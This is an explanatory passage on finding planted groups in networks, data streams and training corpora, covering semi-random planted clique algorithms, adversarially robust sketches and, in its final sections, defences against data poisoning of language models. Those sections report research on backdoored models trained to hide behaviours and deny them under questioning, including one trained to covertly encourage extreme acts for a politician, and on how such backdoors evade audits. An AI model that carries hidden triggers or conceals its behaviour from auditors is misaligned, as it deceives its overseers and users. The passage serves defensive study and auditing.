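Semidefinite programming is a kind of optimisation in which the unknowns are vectors and which efficient algorithms can solve. Khanna (2021), in *Exact recovery of Planted Cliques in Semi-random graphs*, credits Feige and Krauthgamer with the version that finds cliques of order √n despite a monotone adversary. It works as follows:

1. Every item gets a vector of length 1, and any two items without a link must get perpendicular vectors.
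2. The program also chooses one reference vector of length 1.
3. Each item scores the square of its vector's dot product with the reference vector, and the program maximises the total.

If all k members of a clique are assigned the reference vector, and the other items are assigned vectors perpendicular to it and to one another, the total is k. When the clique was placed at random and k is at least some constant times √n, this is almost surely the highest possible total, and the members are the items whose vectors nearly match the reference.

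Deleting a link adds a rule that one more pair of vectors must be perpendicular. Extra rules can't raise the highest total. They can't lower it either, because the adversary may not delete the clique's own links, so the clique's solution still satisfies every rule. Any best solution after the deletions was also allowed before them, with the same total, so it still identifies the same members. Counting lacks this property because every deletion changes a count.

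The robust method takes a lot of computation. A billion items have about 2.5 × 10^17 unlinked pairs, each of which adds a constraint, and no solver could handle that many. The method is practical only for much smaller networks, or for a suspicious part of a large one.

### What deletions change about the limits

*Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models* (2025) proves that deletions also make detection impossible if even the densest part of the planted group has far fewer than log n links per member. A star, in which one item links to many others, has fewer than one link per member. Without an adversary, a star is easy to detect because its centre has unusually many links. A monotone adversary can hide the star by deleting as many of the centre's other links as the star added. For denser groups, the paper gives an efficient test that tolerates the deletions, while counts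 of total links and of links per item provably fail.

Recovery seems to suffer less. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) shows that its best possible method and its efficient one both tolerate an adversary who deletes links outside the group and adds links within it. However, *Robust Algorithms for Finding Cliques in Random Intersection Graphs via Sum-of-Squares* (2025) cites a result by Moitra, Perry and Wein that, in networks made of communities, such helpful changes make even partial recovery strictly harder, though the limit moves only by a constant factor.

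### An arbitrary background

In the Feige–Kilian model, the background may contain anything, including other cliques of the same size, so detection has no clear meaning and nobody can be sure which clique was planted. Researchers therefore ask for a short list of about n/k cliques that includes the planted one. *Does robustness imply tractability?* (Steinhardt, 2018) uses a related test, in which the algorithm receives a random member of the group and must name the others.

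The smallest recoverable clique is much larger when the background is arbitrary instead of random. With a random background, exhaustive search could identify a clique of a little over 60 items in a billion. Steinhardt proves that with an arbitrary background, no method can even approximately recover cliques much smaller than √n, about 31,600 for a billion items.

His proof builds a network in which every item belongs to many cliques that look alike. He treats the items as points on a grid and makes a clique from the points on each line, for a range of slopes. Two lines cross at most once, so any two cliques share at most one item. He then shows that this network is nearly indistinguishable from one with a single planted clique and a background designed by the adversary. With a billion items and cliques of 250, each item can belong to roughly 126 cliques, ignoring constants. Someone who knows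 that an item is in the planted group still can't tell which of its cliques is the planted one. Under random planting, a handful of known members was enough to identify the rest of a clique this size.

Recovery becomes possible again a little above √n because the links between the group and the background are still random. Suppose a rival clique of similar size shares t members with the planted one. Each of its other members must link to all t, and only about one background node in 2^t does so by chance. This limits the overlap to about log n members, so the adversary can build separate decoys but not near-copies of the real group.

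### Closing the gap to √n

Efficient algorithms took longer to approach this limit. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant gave one for cliques a logarithmic factor above n^(2/3), and McKenzie, Mehta and Trevisan removed that factor. *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (Buhai, Kothari and Steurer, 2023) reached n^(1/2+ε) for any ε > 0, though the running time grows as n^(O(1/ε)). Błasiok and colleagues followed with a much simpler algorithm, and *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (Guruswami and Wang, 2025) showed that it works for smaller cliques than its inventors had proved. The table sets the unknown constants to 1 and uses natural logarithms.

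| Result | Clique size | In a billion items | Allows deletions between group and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie, Mehta and Trevisan | n^(2/3) | 1 million | Yes |
| Buhai and colleagues, ε = 0.1 | n^0.6 | 250,000 | Yes |
| Błasiok and colleagues | √n × (log n)² | 14 million | No |
| Guruswami and Wang | √(n log n) | 144,000 | No |
| Steinhardt's lower limit | √n | 31,600 | Applies either way |

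The third row improves on the first only when n is extremely large. Even at a billion items, the squared logarithm more than cancels the gain, so the later analysis matters in practice as well as in theory.

The algorithm of Błasiok and colleagues scores two items by how far their links agree, adding 1 for each of the n items that both or neither link to and subtracting 1 for the rest. Two members of the group agree on all k of its members, so they score about k, while a member and an outsider should score about zero, in both cases give or take √n. A naive version picks an item at random, guesses that its group is everything that scores above k/2 with it, and repeats until it has probably picked a member.

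The adversary can defeat the naive version by designing an outsider's links to agree with those of many members at once. Each outsider can fool the comparison for up to about n²/k² members, which is 25 million when k is 200,000. That exceeds the size of the group, so every comparison could fail. The naive version has been proven to work only when the group has more than about n^(3/4) items, or 5.6 million.

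The improved version picks three items, multiplies their rows of +1s and −1s entry by entry, and compares other items with the product. If all three are members, the product still has a +1 for every member, so the scores work as before. Each outsider can still spoil only about 25 million combinations, but the group now contains 8 × 10^15 ordered triples, so a typical triple admits about three of the billion outsiders, ignoring constants. A final check of links removes them.

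In the version without deletions, the gap between what can be identified and what can be identified efficiently nearly vanishes, because most of the cliques in that gap under random planting can't be identified at all when the background is arbitrary. Błasiok and colleagues suspect that deletions may bring some of the gap back, because their method relies on random links between the group and the background.

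Their running time grows as n^2.87, which is about 10^26 steps for a billion items. The result is therefore a guide to what structure survives an adversary, but the algorithms are practical only for far smaller networks.

Allowing an arbitrary background also helps when its structure is unknown. Steinhardt points out that real social networks have hubs with very many links and many dense communities, and random planting rules out both. A guarantee that holds for any background doesn't require a model of either. Khanna takes a position between random and arbitrary backgrounds, allowing several structured regions as long as none comes close to containing a clique of size k. The clique size required for recovery then grows with the square root of the number of regions. Kumar, Louis and Paul (2022), in *Exact recovery algorithm for Planted Bipartite Graph in Semi-random Graphs*, get a similar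 threshold of √(n log n) for a hidden two-sided group, again by assuming that the background contains nothing like it. Real services seldom meet that assumption, since families and offices look like small coordinated groups.

### When the adversary picks the members

In Feige and Grinberg's model, the background is still random, but an adversary with unlimited computing power inspects it before choosing the group's members. The adversary can then hide the group from a method that counts links by making a clique of the 200,000 items with the fewest links among a billion. These items start about 3.8 standard deviations below the average number of links, and the clique raises each by 6.3, to about 2.5 above average. Nearly 6 million clean items have at least as many links.

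A cleverer placement misleads semidefinite programming. The adversary first picks 14 items at random. Each other item has a 1 in 2^14 chance of linking to all 14, so about 61,000 items do. The adversary then links 50,000 of these to one another to form a clique. The 14 original items are outside this planted clique but link to every member of it. The largest clique among the 14 typically has about five items, and adding those to the planted clique makes a clique of about 50,005, so the planted clique is no longer the largest.

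The effect on the vectors is even larger. In the general version of the example, the starting set has slightly under half of log n items. It increases the size of the largest clique by about 2 log log n, but it increases the program's highest total by about √(log n), which is larger when n is large. The best vectors then no longer correspond to any clique.

Feige and Grinberg repair the method by showing that the damage is always small. However the adversary chooses, the total rises above k by at most a constant times log n, provided that k is at least 10√n. Their algorithm then works as follows:

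1. It solves the program and keeps the items whose vectors lie close to the reference vector. All but about log n of these are planted members, and at most about log n members are missing.
2. It collects every item with links to at least three quarters of k of the items it kept. This set contains the largest clique and about log n others.
3. It removes the others by trial. If two items in the set have no link, at least one must go, so the algorithm tries both choices and repeats. Only about log n items have to go, which keeps the number of branches manageable.

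The proof has to cover every possible placement at once, and there are about 10^156,000 ways to choose 31,600 items from a billion. Guessing a few members extends the method to cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √n. So at a link density of one half, an adversary who only chooses the members gains at most a constant factor over random placement. The algorithm returns the largest clique, which may differ from the planted one in a few members.

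### Sparse links and a hardness result

Choosing where to put the group helps an adversary even less when links are rare. If any two of a billion accounts have a one in a million chance of a link, chance produces about 170 million cliques of three (groups in which every pair is linked) and probably none of four. Feige and Grinberg's algorithm for sparse networks finds the largest clique wherever the adversary plants it, because any clique that can't be extended is determined by its members outside the planted group. Planting a clique therefore can't create more such cliques than the number of cliques that chance had already produced, and an algorithm can list them all.

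The result reverses for an independent set, a group whose members have no links to one another. Suppose a million accounts each have about 1,000 random links, and half the accounts form an independent set. If chance picks that half, its members have only about 500 links each, so they are easy to spot. Feige and Grinberg prove that when an adversary picks it, finding an independent set of that size is NP-hard for sparse networks in general. An efficient algorithm that reliably found one would give efficient randomised algorithms for thousands of problems that most researchers believe have none.

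The proof hides a hard problem inside the network. A large sparse random network contains, by chance, many copies of any small and even sparser network, including ones whose largest independent set is hard to compute. The adversary finds such a copy and plants a group made of the copy's largest independent set plus many accounts with no links to the copy. To find a group of the full size, a searcher has to solve the hard problem. Adding one more copy barely changes a random network, so anyone could hide a small network this way and use the search algorithm to find its largest independent set.

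This is less of a problem in practice than in theory, because an approximate method still finds almost the whole group. In this example it misses at most about √n × log n members, or 14,000 of 500,000 if the constant is 1. The hard puzzle is also small enough to solve by brute force, since at this density it has fewer than n^(1/4) items, or about 31 for a million accounts. The hardness becomes serious only in networks much larger than any real one.

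### Less memory, and a stronger adversary

The adversary also raises the memory that a streaming search needs. For 100 accounts that share 100 features in the million-by-million table, the lower bound under random planting came to about 5,000 bits for one pass. With a monotone adversary, Garg and colleagues prove a bound of about

n² / (P k³)

in place of n²/(P k⁴), ignoring logarithms and constants. With n at a million and k at 100, one pass needs about 10^6 bits.

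The proof gives the members a shared random pattern over k columns. In about half of these columns every member has a "yes", and in the rest every member has a "no". An adversary could produce the same pattern by starting with a smaller shared block and deleting the members' yeses in the other columns. Averaged over possible patterns, a member's row is exactly as random as any other row, so counting yeses doesn't help identify members. A block of k columns is therefore enough to hide the group, instead of about 2k², so there are many more places where it could be.

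An adversary makes detection harder, especially for algorithms with almost no memory. Under random planting, a single counter of all the yeses detects groups of around √n, or 1,000 accounts. With a monotone adversary, the bound rules out any such algorithm with a constant number of passes until the group size k is about n^(2/3), or 10,000. Garg and colleagues think it possible that none works even when k is close to n. A one-pass method with about n²/k² bits, or 10^8 here before logarithmic factors, still works despite the adversary's deletions.

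### Timing is placement too

An adversary who controls when items arrive can defeat a search without changing the items. The 16,000-item window was likely to find a value repeated 250 times in a billion items because two copies would probably fall close together by chance. An adversary can space the copies evenly, 4 million items apart. The window must then cover 4 million items to hold two copies, which raises its memory from 120 kilobytes to 30 megabytes.

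An adversary can defeat other methods by bunching the copies together. The low-memory algorithm of Braverman and colleagues looks for a value that comes back about once in every stretch of 4 million items. If all 250 copies arrive within one stretch, it will probably miss them, although a window would catch them immediately. The order of arrival doesn't affect Count-Sketch, because it keeps only sums.

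How the data arrives can matter even more than where the group appears in it. Garg and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which an algorithm must build a set of items with no links between them, such that no other item can be added. If each item arrives together with all its links to earlier items, the algorithm can add every item that has no link to the set so far. For a million items, storing the set takes at most about 20 million bits. If the links arrive one at a time in an order chosen by an adversary, the task needs on the order of n² bits for n items, or 10^12 for a million.

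For planted cliques, earlier researchers proved the n²/(P k⁴) lower bound on memory when links arrive in adversarial order. Garg and colleagues proved the same bound for the two-sided version in an easier setting, where whole rows arrive in random order, so random order doesn't remove the need for memory.

A developer with a stored corpus can shuffle it, which turns any arrival order into a random one. A company watching a live log can't, and would not want to, because timing is much of its evidence. The earlier pair of accounts matched on 40 of their 50 actions, which gave them a SynchroTrap similarity of 0.67. If both accounts pick their times at random within a week, typically fewer than one of the 40 matches will fall within an hour, and the similarity drops to about 0.005. But the accounts still share 40 targets, where chance predicts 0.0025, so a search that ignores time would still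 find them.

### Which detectors depend on random planting

Few working tools depend on random planting in the way the theorems do, but many depend on some weaker assumption about placement:

| Method | What it assumes about the group | How an adversary can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Counting links in total or per account | Members' other links are typical | Keep the members' other activity low |
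| Basic spectral search for a dense group | The background is noise | Build a larger decoy |
| Window search for a repeated value | Copies fall at random positions | Space the copies evenly |
| SynchroTrap and DenseAlert | Members act close together in time | Spread the actions out |
| FRAUDAR | The group is the densest part of the network | Build a denser decoy |
| Misra–Gries and Count-Sketch | Members share an exact value that is common enough to stand out | Vary the value |

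FRAUDAR's guarantee holds for every network, including one an adversary arranged. But it concerns only density, so an adversary can use cheap accounts to build a dense decoy that draws the search away from a smaller group that matters more. Removing each dense group and searching again helps, but the adversary can build more decoys.

The tools companies use to detect coordinated accounts rely mainly on the limits that time and money put on where an operator can place the group. An operator who must deliver follows by a customer's deadline can spread them over the days until then, but not over a year. The operator could wait longer or rent more IP addresses, but either would make the campaign less profitable. Planted clique models leave out these limits, so they give the adversary more freedom than most operators have.

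Published tests tend to give the adversary too little freedom. For example, Shin and colleagues packed each fake review attack into one day. The error rates from such tests are for groups that made no attempt to avoid the search being tested.

Corpus tools have a further protection because the developer randomly picks MinHash's hash functions and can also assign documents to shards at random. If an attacker could predict which of Olmo's 56 shards each page would go to, for instance because the developer sorted pages by website, they could put one copy of a passage in each shard and all 56 would survive deduplication. Random assignment prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't know the random numbers.

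## What happens when the adversary can react to the detector?

An attacker who can't see a detector's random numbers may still learn about them from its decisions. When a company closes some of an operator's accounts and leaves others open, the operator can compare the two sets and change how the next accounts behave. An attacker whose page is missing from a published corpus can infer that a filter rejected it. An attacker who uses a detector's decisions in this way is called an adaptive adversary.

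Feedback can also arise without an attacker, as when database users refine each query after seeing the previous result (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026, *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*).

### Why a guarantee fails once answers leak

Count-Sketch, the table of signed tallies that estimates how often each value occurs, relies on random hash functions. For any fixed stream, almost every choice of hash functions gives accurate estimates, but for every choice, some streams give bad ones. An attacker who fixes the stream in advance is very unlikely to hit one of these streams, but an attacker who sees estimates along the way can use them to construct one.

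Random sampling can fail when the attacker reacts to it. Woodruff and Zhou describe a game in which a detector keeps a random few of the numbers it receives and the attacker sees which ones. After each kept number the attacker sends a slightly larger one, and after each rejected number a slightly smaller one, so every kept number is smaller than every rejected one. If the detector keeps 100 of 10,000 numbers, they are the 100 smallest, and the median of its sample is around the 50th smallest number instead of the 5,000th. The attack needs extremely fine distinctions between numbers, so it would not work unchanged on something like login times.

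Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* that the standard form of Count-Sketch fails even if the attacker sees only which values it reports as frequent. In their simulations, the attack needed about 5 × (rows in the table) × b² rounds, where b is the error the attacker creates, in units of the sketch's normal noise. By that rule, the 15-row table described earlier for finding 250 copies would be off by one unit of noise after about 75 rounds and by four units after about 1,200. Its 3.8 million counters don't help, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of buckets per row. However, each round requires a whole new set of data rather than one account, so the attack would take far more than 1,200 accounts.

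Count-Sketch is a linear sketch, so every number it stores is a weighted sum of the values' counts, with weights fixed at the start. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, studied linear sketches that estimate the overall size of a list of n counts (the square root of the sum of their squares). They proved that unless such a sketch stores almost n numbers, an efficient attacker who sees only its answers can find inputs on which it is wrong by more than any chosen factor. The number of queries needed is polynomial in the size of the sketch and in that factor, so it can still be very large. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can lower counts as well as raise them, so it doesn't cover a log that only grows.

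A deterministic algorithm makes no random choices that an attacker could discover and exploit. The Misra–Gries algorithm is deterministic, so its 4 million counters will hold any value that occurs at least 250 times in a billion items, however the attacker reacts.

### Sketch switching

Randomised sketches can also be made safe. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues observed in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020) that a sketch leaks less if its published answer rarely changes. They define the flip number as the most times the true answer can change by a given factor during the stream. For example, if the number of distinct items in a stream that only grows rises from one to a billion, it can increase by 10% only about 220 times.

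Their method, sketch switching, works as follows:

1. Start many copies of the sketch, each with its own random choices, and feed every item to all of them.
2. Publish an estimate, and keep publishing the same number as long as the active copy's estimate stays close to it.
3. When the active copy's estimate moves too far away, publish its new estimate, retire that copy and make the next one active.

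While the published number stays the same, the attacker learns nothing new from it. The items the attacker would send during that time are therefore fixed before the active copy reveals anything, so the ordinary guarantee for a fixed stream applies to that copy. Once the algorithm publishes an estimate from that copy, it stops relying on the copy.

The method needs one copy per change. For an error of 10%, the flip number in the proof counts changes of 1.25%, so a billion-item stream needs about 1,700 copies. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues reduce this number by restarting retired copies. This works because the part of the stream that a restarted copy misses soon becomes a negligible share of the total. Memory then grows by a factor of about (1/ε) × ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Ignoring constants, that factor is 23 for an error of 10%.

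The same factor applies to finding frequent values, even if the attacker sees the full list at every step. Detecting 250 copies among a billion mostly distinct items requires an ε of about 0.008, which makes the factor about 600. The 15-megabyte Count-Sketch would grow to around 9 gigabytes. Misra–Gries is deterministic, so it needs no such increase and uses 48 megabytes. Later methods remove most of the extra memory for randomised sketches, but Misra–Gries is simpler for a group this small.

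*L_p Sampling in Distributed Data Streams with Applications to Adversarial Robustness* (2025) adapts sketch switching to streams spread over several servers. The simple version sends more messages between the servers than necessary, while a more complicated one sends close to the minimum.

### Hiding the random choices

Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, reuse the same copies for many answers. Differential privacy is a property of methods whose output would be almost equally likely if any one record in the data were different. It normally protects people's records. Hassidim and colleagues use it to protect each copy's random choices:

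1. Feed every item to all the copies, and count how many of them disagree with the published number.
2. Add random noise to that count. If the result is below roughly half the copies, publish the same number again.
3. Otherwise, publish an approximate median of the copies' estimates, chosen with enough randomness that no single copy can move it much.

The attacker can't learn much about any one copy, so most copies stay accurate on the stream the attacker builds. Each new median leaks a little information, but the total leakage grows only as the square root of the number of medians. The memory therefore grows with the square root of the flip number.

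The table compares the two methods for a stream of a billion items, a 10% error and a 1% chance of failure. It sets the unknown constant in Hassidim and colleagues' bound to 1 and does not account for differences in copy size.

| Changes to the published answer | Copies with basic sketch switching | Copies with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 5,900 |
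| 1 million | 1 million | about 59,000 |

The noise settings in the published algorithm suggest that the constant is at least 16. If so, differential privacy would save memory only beyond about a million changes.

Cohen and colleagues build the noise into the sketch. Their version uses memory proportional to the number of reported values and to the square root of the number of rounds. For 100 reported values, it uses about a tenth as much memory as the general method.

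### Streams with deletions

Counts can fall as well as rise when a searcher subtracts last month's crawl from this month's or drops events after a day. The true answer can then change as often as the stream does, and both methods need much more memory. *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (2025) reports that the best known safe algorithm for estimating the second frequency moment of a stream of m updates uses about m^0.4 memory. Researchers widely conjectured that a safe algorithm would need memory proportional to the number of possible values.

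Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, disproved the conjecture with an algorithm whose memory grows only as a power of log n. A linear sketch makes all its random choices at the start, so an attacker has the whole stream to discover them. The new algorithm starts fresh sketches partway through, which contain none of the earlier data. It estimates the total moment by adding the moments of the old and new data, which is accurate when the two are unrelated, and checks the sum against an older sketch. If the sum is wrong, the new data must resemble the old, so the algorithm can use the new data to learn about the old. It therefore needs the older sketch's answers only a limited number of times, which protects that sketch's random choices.

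For a billion updates, m^0.4 is only about 4,000 before logarithmic factors, so the new algorithm may not save memory at that size. It matters because memory use no longer grows as a power of the stream's length. The same paper covers frequent values, and *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (2026) extends the result to counts of distinct items.

A follow-up, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reduces the memory's dependence on the error ε from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². This cuts memory use by up to 10,000-fold at an error of 1%, and the memory required is close to the minimum possible without an adversary.

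The paper also addresses how many times the same sample can be reused to tune a detector. Suppose a company uses a sample of ordinary accounts to estimate what share of such accounts each proposed rule would flag. If every new rule depends on the results for the last one, the rules gradually come to fit the sample, and the estimates stop being accurate for other accounts. The table shows how many such estimates a million records can provide that are accurate to within one percentage point, ignoring logarithmic factors.

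| Method | Safe number of estimates |
|---|---|
| New records for every estimate | 100 |
| Noise added to each estimate (2015–2016) | 10,000 |
| Method from the 2026 paper | about 100 million |

If the ignored factors meant that every method needed 20 times as many records, the last figure would fall to about 160,000 and the first to 5. An error of one percentage point is also much too coarse for a detector allowed only one false flag in a million.

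### Delays, fresh randomness and silence

These results suggest that a company can enforce its rules without exposing the detector if it closes accounts in weekly batches and uses a sketch with new hash functions for each batch. The attacker can't react between two closures in the same batch, and earlier batches reveal nothing about hash functions that the company has not used yet. The ordinary guarantee therefore holds for every batch, however many accounts it contains. A year of weekly batches takes 52 copies of the 15-megabyte sketch, or 780 megabytes. Closing 1,000 accounts a day one at a time, with a new copy for each, would take 365,000 copies a year, or about 5.5 terabytes. A company that stores its log can instead reread it with new hash functions before each batch.

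Delay lets the harm continue until the next batch. Fraud detection like Grab's depends on blocking a group soon after its first few transactions. The owner of a hijacked account also waits longer to get it back.

Showing the attacker less has a similar effect. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that one sketch is enough if its chance of failure is small enough to cover every history of answers the attacker might see. If a detector reveals one yes or no a week, there are 2^52 possible histories in a year. For sketches whose memory grows with log(1/failure rate), covering all of them takes about nine times the memory needed for a 1% failure rate on a fixed stream. A list of closed accounts reveals far more than one yes or no, so this argument favours measures users can't see, such as leaving an account's Likes out of the public count.

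Innocent people affected by silent measures can't appeal decisions they don't know about, and outsiders can't count the mistakes. Anthropic doesn't publish its detectors' thresholds and error rates, which gives operators less information for evading detection but also prevents readers from judging how often the detectors are wrong.

Developers of open corpora face a milder version of this conflict. Anyone can search a published corpus for a planted page, and anyone with the filtering code and its random seeds can privately test new pages as often as they like. A developer could publish the code immediately, release the seeds after the run and draw new ones for the next corpus. Outsiders could then check the work, but only after the seeds were released.

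Fresh randomness doesn't hide the detector's rule. An attacker could learn a cutoff, such as SynchroTrap's minimum cluster size, by running groups of many sizes at once and seeing which ones are closed in a single batch. Varying the cutoff randomly between batches would make it harder to learn, but the company would treat identical groups differently.

### Training on data that keeps arriving

The same feedback can occur when a developer keeps training a model on new data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compares two threat models. In the semi-online setting, which Wang and Chaudhuri introduced in 2018, the attacker knows the entire clean stream, can insert a limited number of examples anywhere and cares only about the final model. In the fully online setting, the attacker knows only the data so far, can add examples only at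 set positions and tries to keep the model's errors high throughout.

Both models assume that the attacker already knows the filter, so the attacker learns nothing new from its decisions. The 2019 study used logistic regression, a simple classifier. A filter that only limited the size of each example was weak, because the number of poisoned examples needed grew only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wanted. Filters worked well when the classes were easy to tell apart and less well on harder problems. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that an image classifier's accuracy could fall from 82% to 28% in a single update after a period of looking normal.

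The main language-model experiments, by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, fixed the poison before training began, so they don't show what an attacker could gain by examining one version of a model and adjusting the poison for the next. Each released model gives the attacker feedback, because they can test whether a trigger works. A developer who trains a new model every few months gives an attacker a few chances a year to do this, while one who updates a model daily on user conversations gives hundreds.

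A filter may also have to catch more poisoned documents if the same model keeps training on new data. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents a month and a filter removes 60% of them. The 100 that remain each month might be harmless alone, but after three months the model would have trained on 300. In the Pythia runs of Souly and colleagues, success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned samples processed. This suggests that the monthly remainders could add up, although clean training between them would weaken the backdoor.

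## What can be done when the group cannot be found in advance?

Some groups will get past every search and filter. The developer can wait for a clue and work backwards from it, or limit the damage an undetected group can do.

### Searching once there is a clue

If users report that a model writes gibberish whenever a certain string appears in a prompt, the developer can reread the corpus and list every document that contains the string. Listing 250 documents takes about 2 kilobytes of memory. A billion 6-kilobyte documents total 6 terabytes, which one machine can read in under two hours at a gigabyte per second. The search would find a group of three as easily as a group of 250. Knowing the trigger also lets the developer target the backdoor with corrective training.

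The developer may know only the behaviour and not its cause. If a model sometimes switches from English to German, for example, the developer can run a lightweight classifier over the corpus and keep the documents that contain the same switch. Suppose it keeps all 250 poisoned documents and one clean document in 10,000. About 100,000 clean documents remain, so the group's share rises from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 400.

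With 4,096-number representations and isotropic noise, the spectral method then needs members to lie about 9 standard deviations from the clean average, instead of the earlier 90. If the members are linked to one another as in the planted clique problem, a group of 250 among 100,000 is also well above the minimum of about 105 for the best efficient methods.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

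A text search isn't enough when clean documents contain the trigger too. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a backdoor that made the open model Qwen3-8B give wrong answers only when the trigger appeared in certain contexts. The training data also contained the trigger in other contexts, with correct answers, so a search for it would return examples that caused the backdoor along with ones that didn't.

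Data attribution methods start from an unwanted output and estimate how much each training example contributed to it. The best-known are influence functions, which score a training example z against an output q:

score = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(q) is the gradient of the model's loss on q, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that loss fastest, and g(z) is the same for z. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A large positive score means extra training on z would make q more likely.

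For a model with 13 billion parameters, H has about 1.7 × 10^20 entries, far too many to store. Practical methods replace it with much smaller matrices and often compress the gradients as well. Computing a gradient for every document still requires running the model forwards and backwards over the whole corpus, which takes about as much computation as one pass of training. The gradients of a billion documents take up 16 terabytes when each is compressed to 4,096 numbers, and later queries then need little computation. A developer who first narrows the corpus to 100,000 suspect documents avoids nearly all of this computation and storage.

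Accuracy depends on the method. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 250 of 5,000 clean instruction examples (5%) by adding a short trigger and changing the tone of the answer. Gradient-based methods did poorly, which the researchers attributed to how similar the clean and poisoned examples were. Their own method, which uses the model's internal representations, found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

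That test had only 4,750 clean examples. Even a method that made no mistakes on them could have a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,600, which would flag about 630,000 clean documents in a corpus of a billion. The result is therefore good evidence for fine-tuning sets but little evidence for pretraining.

The developer also has to choose what to measure, a choice that *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* calls critical for attribution. Examples about a question's subject may score highly because they make any fluent answer on that subject more likely. Comparing the scores for the same question with and without the trigger would remove much of that effect.

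Another approach is elimination. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on tracing backdoored code suggestions, describes PoiF, a 2022 method that repeatedly clusters the training data and discards clusters until the poison is left. Halving a corpus of a billion documents down to 250 would take about 22 rounds, and for pretraining, even one retraining run per round is too expensive. Retraining can also miss the poison. If a split puts 125 poisoned documents in each half, each half may contain too few to plant the backdoor, and both will appear clean.

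### What audits of finished models catch

Tracing needs an observed behaviour, and a backdoor is designed not to show itself. An audit tries to provoke the behaviour before users do.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. A language model agent questioned each version and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

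The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across tools, the agent averaged 51.3% on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had lighter training against confessing it. It averaged 22.2% on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On this second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a clean model.

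Behaviours that appear only in narrow circumstances are harder to find, and backdoors are the extreme case. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations. When the auditor didn't know who the politician was, five ways of questioning the models, from asking directly to letting the model write the user's side, revealed nothing in more than 3,000 responses, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 5 responses out of 30 (17%).

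An auditor could test every combination of politician and circumstance on a list. With 50 politicians, 100 circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, that takes 100,000 conversations. It also works only if the list includes the right pair.

Reading the training data worked better in this case. A language model rated how concerning it found 100 random transcripts from each of three datasets. In the dataset that was 12.5% poisoned, 5 of the 7 transcripts with the highest rating were poisoned. The figures were 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. These counts are small, but they give a false positive rate near 2%. That rate is tolerable when one example in 30 is poisoned, but far too high when one document in 4 million is.

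The audits in *Phantom Transfer* follow the same pattern. When the models were questioned directly, a judge model rated every answer from those with a planted preference as suspicious, compared with 30% of answers from a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation, barely separated poisoned models from the clean one in either case.

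Access to a model's weights allows a different kind of audit. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't try to set off the backdoor at all:

1. Take a public model believed to be clean, and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts.
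3. Rank the prompts by how far the two models' activations differ.

The ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy everything except the hidden behaviour. The two models then differ most on prompts near the trigger, so the auditor can rank groups of prompts by that difference and read the top of the list for hints. For a test backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the ranking of 518 groups scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and random order averages 0.18. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, the ranking scored 0.40, against 0.17 for random order.

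The team deliberately included a few prompt groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. They trained their own backdoors on data in which about 5% of examples had the trigger, a far larger share than 250 documents in a pretraining corpus. They did not test whether such a small share leaves a visible difference. They also tried training the suspect model to stay close to the public model, and report that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

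Another scanner, Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, looks for the poisoned text itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as trying to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then ranking the strings that recur as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. A trigger recovered this way could then be used in the one-pass search. But the method fails if the model has not memorised its poison, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a model they backdoored. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

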